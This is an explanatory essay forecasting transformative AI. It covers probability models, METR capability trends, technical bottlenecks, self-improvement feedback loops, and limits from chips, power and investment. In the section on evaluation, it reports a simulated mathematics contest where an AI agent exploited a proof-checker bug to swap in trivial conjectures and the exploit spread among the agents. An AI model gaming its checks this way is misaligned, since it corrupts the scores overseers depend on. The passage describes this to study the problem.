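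These estimates deliberately exclude most of what people know about AI, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much compute AGI might need, and what AI researchers expect. Davidson meant them as a starting point for someone who would then consider that evidence. A person who thinks recent progress shows that AGI is close should end up well above 8%, which would not contradict the model.

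The models also don't include a separate risk that research will end. If effort keeps growing without limit, AGI is certain to arrive eventually in every version except the one that makes it impossible. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a permanent halt to the calendar-year version, with F = 300 and 70 failures, gives research only about a 19% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 83% in the first example. Both examples use the same halt rate, but here the yearly chance of success starts at about 0.27% instead of 5% and then declines.

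### Ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043

Most models leave out the causes of interruption, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) assigns a probability to each of the main ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, and both thought AGI likely in the long run.

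Their target is much more demanding than the existence of AGI. By "transformative AGI" they mean systems that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, taken as $25 an hour, and that are already in use on a large scale. An AGI as intelligent as a person but very expensive to run would not count. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities together. They also give a version of the estimate for 2100.

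| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | No longer a constraint |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 99% |
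| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI-caused delay does not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All of the above | 0.4% | 41% |

The last five conditions together give about a 38% chance of avoiding every kind of derailment by 2043, and so a 62% chance of at least one. The first five conditions lower the total much more, since they multiply to only about 1.1%. A guarantee of peace, health, prosperity and light regulation would therefore raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

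Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that the two figures for deliberate slowing are guesses. They expect governments to act if machines that think and talk threaten people's jobs and national security, and they point out that societies have held back human cloning and nuclear power. They also think early AGIs might advise people to slow down or make them do so. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war, partly because a country close to AGI might frighten its rivals into attacking, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay success past the deadline. The pandemic figure combines 95% for natural outbreaks with 95% for engineered ones. They put the chance of a depression at 10% over twenty years and assume half of depressions would cause enough delay to matter.

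A derailment in this sense is usually a delay. They expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will arrive in the last few years before then, so losing even a few years could be enough to miss the date. The 62% therefore can't serve as a permanent-halt rate in the simple formula. Their figures for 2100 are closer to a permanent-halt rate, since they say that by then an interruption matters only if it leaves people durably unable or unwilling to build transformative AGI. Those five figures multiply to about a 72% chance of avoiding such an interruption. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, the remaining 28% is a little over 0.4% a year, less than half the 1% in the first example, though this rate is still only a conversion of their guesses.

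Several of the conditions, including cheap robots and vast chip production, affect how widely people can use AGI once it exists, not whether research produces it at all. Keeping only the condition about algorithms and the five derailments gives a probability of about 23% by 2043. That is probably still too low, because a first, expensive AGI would come earlier than a cheap one in mass use, leaving less time for anything to go wrong.

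### Is the multiplication a trick?

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps almost always produces a small number. Ten conditions at 60% each give 0.6%, and even ten at 90% give only 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy when the forecaster overstates the difficulty of each step or leaves out other routes to the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the problem themselves and cite a well-known failure. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who had survived five stages would have had a better than 50% chance at the sixth.

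They reply that they did adjust each estimate for success at the earlier steps. For example, they assume that a world on course for transformative AGI builds chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, but also runs a higher risk of war and regulation. They add that the steps are general enough to cover many technical routes, and that their 41% estimate for 2100 proves the method can produce a large probability.

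The last argument only shows that the method doesn't always produce tiny numbers, since it gives 41% for one date. The conditional estimates for 2043 could still be far too low. The multiplication itself is sound, because the probability of two events together is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not they are related. Critics dispute whether the ten numbers really are conditional in this way.

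The first five look closely related. A better algorithm might let an AGI learn faster, cost less to run and control a robot more skilfully. If meeting the hardest of the five conditions guaranteed the rest, their joint probability would be 16% instead of 1.1%, and the total would be about 6%. Correlation among the five could not raise the total further without changing the 16% itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to make this kind of adjustment and stress how hard it is to get far above 10%. Even doubling all five technical probabilities (capped at 100%) and removing both kinds of deliberate slowing gives a total of only about 14%.

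The derailments raise a similar problem. Much of the estimate for war depends on Taiwan, which made all the most advanced AI chips in 2023. But the fifth condition already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, after which Taiwan might matter much less. The authors accepted this criticism and said they had perhaps relied too much on the current distribution of factories. Regulation also overlaps with the technical steps. Strict rules would probably slow progress in algorithms and chips, so if both have advanced fast enough to meet the deadline, strict rules are less likely to have been in force.

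Critics also pointed out that if the first five conditions are met only just before 2043, a war or pandemic has hardly any time left to derail anything. The authors replied that the derailments do not come afterwards. The first five estimates are for a world without major interruptions, and the last five give the chance that an interruption derails such a world. This makes the calculation coherent, but only if the first five figures do not already allow for interruptions.

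The most damaging objection is that the model includes five kinds of bad luck but no separate terms for good luck. An international race or an investment boom could bring in far more money than expected, or an early, expensive AGI could solve the remaining engineering problems. If each of these three had a 5% chance of meeting a deadline that would otherwise be missed, the combined chance would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%, still several times the published figure. The authors agreed that they had given these cases no explicit probability and that including them would be reasonable.

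In the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a very fast acceleration was unlikely. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered steam engines, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but growth didn't suddenly explode in either case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected factories and power stations to take years to build, however clever the designers were. These are good reasons to doubt such an acceleration, but they are not strong enough to put its probability close to zero, as a total below 1% requires.

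### Which of the ten estimates later events affect

The lowest of the ten probabilities, at 16%, is the one for the cost of running an AGI, so it has the most room to rise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. Genewein and colleagues more recently estimated that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, which would give more than a 400-fold improvement if it held for that long. Better algorithms would add to this. But raising this one probability to 60% and leaving the others alone would bring the combined probability to only about 1.5%.

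Advances in training affect the second condition. Rewarding correct answers works well in mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check results and run many attempts at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried mainly about skills such as driving, where practice is slow and mistakes are harmful, so success in mathematics addresses only part of their concern. New chip factories and power stations affect the fifth condition, and factories outside Taiwan also affect the estimate for war.

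Laws and company pauses since 2023 are evidence about the 70% estimate for regulation, though a pause of a few weeks would hardly count as a derailment unless success came very close to the deadline. A company that stops work because its own system misbehaved is harder to classify. The system caused the delay, but humans decided to stop, and the 90% estimate for AI-caused delay was about AGIs that warn people to slow down or act to slow progress themselves.

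## Capability trends and the technical limits that could end them

Researchers can now measure some of the recent AI progress that Davidson left out of his estimates. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help.

### How fast capability has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a job that takes a competent programmer two hours. The system may need only minutes for that job, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do rather than how long the system can keep working.

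For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then tries each task six times. Its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR describes the procedure on a regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

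OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours late that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about seventeen.

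Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the tests. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks, compared with 89 on the newer set. The newer set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR also corrected a calculation error in March, so the January figures are not final.

AI systems nearly saturated METR's tests within about fourteen months of the tests' launch. In March 2025 the longest tasks took people 16 hours, and the leading public models could manage tasks of about one hour. By January 2026 METR had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, which requires both tasks the system usually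 completes and tasks it usually fails, and METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. He concludes that the acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human completion times used for comparison are also weak at that length, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and had estimated the times for the rest.

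The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, covers more kinds of ability. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point above its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7. Their estimates imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the index should rise by about 15 points a year.

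Anthropic now seems to be progressing faster than it used to. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that capability on the index Anthropic uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that overall progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The unreleased models matter here because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

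### What the trend leaves out

None of this measures the distance to superintelligence. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but horizons that differed widely between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

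The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every answer, that no other agents cooperate or compete, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR agrees that the tasks are tidy and has found that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, though, because a constant bias would overstate every horizon without changing how fast horizons grow. The growth rate would be misleading only if systems were improving faster at tidy tasks than at messy ones, which is quite possible, since developers can train most easily on work that a program can score.

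Requiring higher reliability makes the time horizons much shorter. On METR's older tests, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Even an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would not amount to superintelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that it would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, however long the task. A system could achieve that and still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas. The tests also include nothing like the ten-year expert projects that Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence.

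Ord also warns that the shape of a trend depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Nobody has shown which kind of scale suits general intelligence, so a straight line on the Epoch index does not prove that general intelligence is improving steadily.

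### Obstacles to further progress

Genewein and colleagues do not say which of the bottlenecks they describe would halt progress, but their arguments about the technical ones support some answers better than others.

AI developers face a "data wall" because their demand for training text is growing faster than people write it. By one estimate, high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can write more, but repeated training on a model's own unfiltered output makes later models worse. Developers can get around this by spending compute to improve the output before reusing it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by such a method. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have picked unaided, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. Developers can do something similar in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics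 and code, and they can also generate data from simulations. In those fields, a shortage of text would probably slow progress without halting it. The shortage could last much longer in fields where nobody can quickly tell a better answer from a worse one.

A more serious possibility is that the present method is the wrong one. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods will not reach AGI without additions. Systems still need to keep learning after training and to make sound decisions in changing situations. Developers may manage to add these abilities piece by piece, as they added tools and step-by-step reasoning. But some faults may be built into the method. For example, models may invent facts partly because their training text doesn't label how certain each statement is. If such faults require a completely new approach, progress could stall for years,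 because nobody can predict when someone will find one.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because they understand how objects move, which text alone barely conveys. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error, the model would get through a thousand steps 37% of the time and ten thousand steps almost never.

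Recent progress has seriously weakened the argument about accumulating errors. Horizons grew from minutes to about twelve hours in three years, which is hard to explain if any single mistake ruins a task. Systems now run their own code, detect when it fails and try again. This progress does much less to weaken LeCun's argument about learning, because success at software tasks does not show that a system could learn an unfamiliar physical skill in twenty hours. He wants researchers to build systems that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video. Even if he is right, the field would have to change direction, which would delay success without ruling it out.

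In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, argues that 50% success is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. He also argues that much of the recent gain probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verifiers, rather than from larger models. Some of the most striking results of 2026 fit his account of the gains. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a symbolic verifier check every step of a proof.

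Developers can combine neural networks with attached tools, so which of the two deserves the credit matters little for the prospects of superintelligence. Marcus's point about reliability is stronger, because long research projects contain many steps that no program can check. He also cited the Epoch index as evidence that Mythos was not far above the existing trend. That argument was reasonable for public models in the spring, but METR's November finding, which includes unreleased models, weakens it.

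Another bottleneck, the abstraction barrier, resembles LeCun's worry. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. The group imagines training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but limited to pre-Newtonian science. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They offer no experimental evidence, and human scientists also took centuries to get from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity.

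If the barrier is real, AI systems would have to form concepts from raw observation and test them against the physical world. Experiments on chemical reactions and living things take time, so progress would slow to roughly the speed of experimental science. Individual systems might also stay near human level. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of fast copies working together could still outperform any human organisation, so the barrier might not prevent superintelligence.

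The evaluation problem is that an AI system improves by trying things and keeping whatever scores well, so it needs scores that remain accurate as it gets better. Once systems exceed people, human judges can no longer reliably provide those scores. Systems under strong pressure to score well also find faults in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no way to stop the cheating.

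Developers could have AI systems write new tests, but these may contain new bugs. They could also judge systems by their contributions to real science, but scientific results arrive too slowly to guide rapid training. Genewein and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved and think it could stall self-improvement. Any stall would probably be uneven across fields, because a sound proof checker works however clever the prover is, but there is no comparable way to check a political strategy or a new theory of economics.

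### Harder ideas against more researchers

The remaining technical bottleneck, which Thorstad emphasised, is that research gets harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The chip industry needed decades to expand its workforce that much. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if AI systems could do the researchers' work, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would multiply the number of these systems by 18 in little more than a year.

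Extra researchers help less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. An eighteenfold increase in researchers without a similar increase in experiments might therefore produce much less than 18 times the progress.

Cunningham and colleagues express this race as a testable condition. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, progress still accelerates when the loop's strength exceeds 1, but gradually slows when it is below 1.

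To estimate the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so that a 1% increase in effort brings a 1% gain in efficiency. Using the relation between compute and the Epoch index, they calculate that the loop sustains itself only if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6, where 1 would be self-sustaining. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they suspect that even 9% is too high, because staff probably overstate their gains and human labour is only one part of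 research.

The conclusion is still fragile. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of those points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining.

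The equation dA/dt = kA^r, which Ord discusses, shows how a loop that fades differs from one that accelerates. Here A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Suppose the first doubling takes one year. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so five doublings take 11 years and ten take 75. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, so five take 2.8 years, ten take 3.3, and capability becomes infinite shortly after 3.4 years.

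Capability cannot actually become infinite, and Ord explains where the equation fails. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test one system before that system can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so capability remains finite however much each cycle adds. Solomonoff's speed explosion avoided this limit only because each doubling took half as long as the last, with no minimum.

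In the accelerating example, suppose that each trip round the loop doubles capability and takes at least a month. The first eight doublings still take a little over three years, but after that capability doubles once a month. By the time the original equation gives infinity, capability would be about a thousand times its starting level. That would still be an extraordinary change, and Ord thinks growth like this, faster than exponential for a time but never infinite, is much more likely than infinite growth.

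Ord expects growth to level off eventually. The limit might come from the physics of silicon chips, from the best possible neural network, or from a lack of data about subjects that people rarely write down. Growth might also stall well before reaching these limits because of a weakness in the system that started it. Some improvement loops are slow. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better pretraining run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so on their own they would soon run out of things to improve.

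### How much research AI systems already do

The laboratories mostly publish measures of how much their staff use AI. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring scientific judgement. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

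METR's review of Anthropic is more useful because it tried to measure the effect on the company's overall progress. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in that progress, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use Claude mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

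METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since. It saw no sign of obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it says it has no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of those obstacles changed several times during the review. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

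A direct test of AI models as researchers gave much less impressive results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but not many very original. The models started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so the test may understate what they could do on a less polished problem.

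In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI systems there manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts based on METR's data had projected. Naam has little data from Anthropic, so his findings do not directly contradict METR's estimate for that company. But they suggest that a speed-up on well-defined tasks may not carry over to the messier parts of research.

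Cunningham and colleagues explain why this kind of speed-up might not last, a pattern they call a growth spurt. If a training process has two steps that use equal resources, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Further gains have to come from the other step, which AI may be worse at improving.

Their estimate of the loop's strength is still compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Suppose the strength is 0.5 while staff and chips keep growing at the usual rate. Each improvement then leads to another half its size, so the total approaches twice the original improvement (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). A loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore double the pace of research, but only as long as companies kept adding people and chips at the same rate.

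## Compute, chips, power and money

Whether companies can keep adding chips depends on how much money they can raise and how fast factories and power stations can supply them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. Their estimate combines yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which multiply to 11.25. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold over five years, compared with about 180,000-fold if all three trends continue.

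Investment can't grow by a factor of 2.5 every year for much longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which goes mostly on data centres and the servers inside them. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. At that growth rate, their spending would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, close to the annual output of the United States.

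Their spending is already growing more slowly. Fitzgerald's figures imply a total of about $250 billion in 2024, so it has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since then. He thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, which would be about 1.4 times this year's total. Some of the money is unrelated to AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), so spending on AI has probably grown faster than the total. But even without a crash, replacing 2.5 with 1.4 lowers the growth of effective compute from about elevenfold a year to about sixfold.

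### If compute slows, do algorithms slow too?

The figure of 4.5 assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year regardless of spending, but researchers need chips to run the experiments behind those improvements. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model based on this dependence.

Their first equation is Y = F(AC). Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so AC is effective compute. The second equation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, gives how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. So a fixed amount of experimental compute produces shrinking percentage gains. A keeps growing at a steady percentage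 rate only if E keeps growing, and A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's.

Slower growth in compute therefore slows effective compute in two ways, because C grows more slowly and, after some months, A does too. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute. They also infer, because both horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025, that a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. Together, these imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

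If spending stops rising, the size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. By Genewein's figures, raw compute now grows 3.75-fold a year, and would grow 1.5-fold without the 2.5-fold annual rise in spending. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where algorithmic progress slows along with compute, this would cut the horizon's growth rate to about 31% of its old value and lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 23 months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless, the doubling time would be about 11 months.

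Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Language models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so on logarithmic scales the horizon should rise in a straight line with compute, with the same slope in both families. A shared slope explained about 91% of the variation (an R² of 0.906), with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same body of text, which left the largest one with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

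They don't regard this as decisive, since it comes from only two model families and there is some evidence that the returns to compute decline. They had to estimate the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, which adds some uncertainty. The test also leaves out the more disputed link, from experiments to algorithms, because it compares models with the same algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, under which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI systems first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four, because the tasks today's systems can complete at that level are much shorter, so more of the remaining growth has to happen in the slow years. Whitfill and colleagues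 also tried a version in which the returns to compute gradually decline. It fits the data slightly better and lengthens the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for labour, so it excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems doing research speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. Adding a term for human researchers changes the result only slightly, with a halving of compute growth cutting the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect could be much larger if the model included AI researchers, because their number can grow much faster than any human workforce.

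METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from using AI, not from faster growth in compute, which gives some reason to doubt the exclusion. In the model, progress can't speed up for long unless compute growth does. If METR is right, 2033 is probably too late. But the help from AI could be a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which case a shortage of compute would slow progress again once the spurt ended.

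The spending plans behind the forecast are also out of date. Whitfill and colleagues used a press report with $350 billion in its title. By February 2026, OpenAI was targeting $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a further increase in July, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found an even higher figure in an investor presentation from the same month.

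These totals may not cover the same costs. Even if they do, with compute growing 3.75 times a year, spending 2.4 times as much every year would bring each level of compute forward by only about eight months. Dates in the 2030s depend much more on whether growth still slows after 2028. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would cost $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. New agreements could raise that peak or move it later, while delays and cancellations would lower the total.

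### Electricity, chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 calculations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest of the limits it considered. If training runs keep growing by a factor of four or five each year, they would reach that size by about 2029, six or seven years after GPT-4. The trend could therefore continue for most of the decade, but would then be close to the limit.

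Electricity is a problem because computing capacity grows much faster than energy efficiency. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan collects measurements by Epoch AI and others. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and their energy efficiency by about 1.34, so their power needs grow by a factor of almost 1.9 a year. At that rate, if a leading site uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, its equivalent four years later would need about 12. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but the sites then need very fast connections between them.

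Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, but run length is also limited. It has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a one-year run in about three and a half years. Few developers would want runs much longer than a year, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms could finish first.

Shortages are already slowing data-centre construction. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. According to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), a shortage of power and higher borrowing costs slowed the build-out and made it more expensive. A company can install servers in months, but a new power station or high-voltage line often takes years. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument from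 Epoch AI that lengthening lead times will slow the growth of compute.

Political opposition could add to the delay. In Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimate that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity additions expected in 2028 at risk. If capacity had been due to double that year, losing all of that 30% would leave it at 1.7 times its starting level, and making up the difference would take only about three more months of building at the planned rate.

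The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of electricity. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. If one region runs short of power, developers can build elsewhere, but a fire, an earthquake or a war over Taiwan could cut off new chips for all of them at once. They could continue research with the chips they already had, but their compute would stop growing.

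Adding chips also helps less if they are often idle, waiting for data. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or among thousands of chips, can take up most of the running time. New hardware designs or better software might ease this. In 2026 Google Research released TurboQuant, a way to run models with far less memory. Investors sold shares in memory makers, fearing that demand would fall, though one analyst thought lower costs might increase demand in the long run.

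### Where the money comes from

The large technology companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of their own income. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent company, borrowed $28.7 billion in that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

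Borrowing will probably rise further. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Bank of America thinks capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion that year, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

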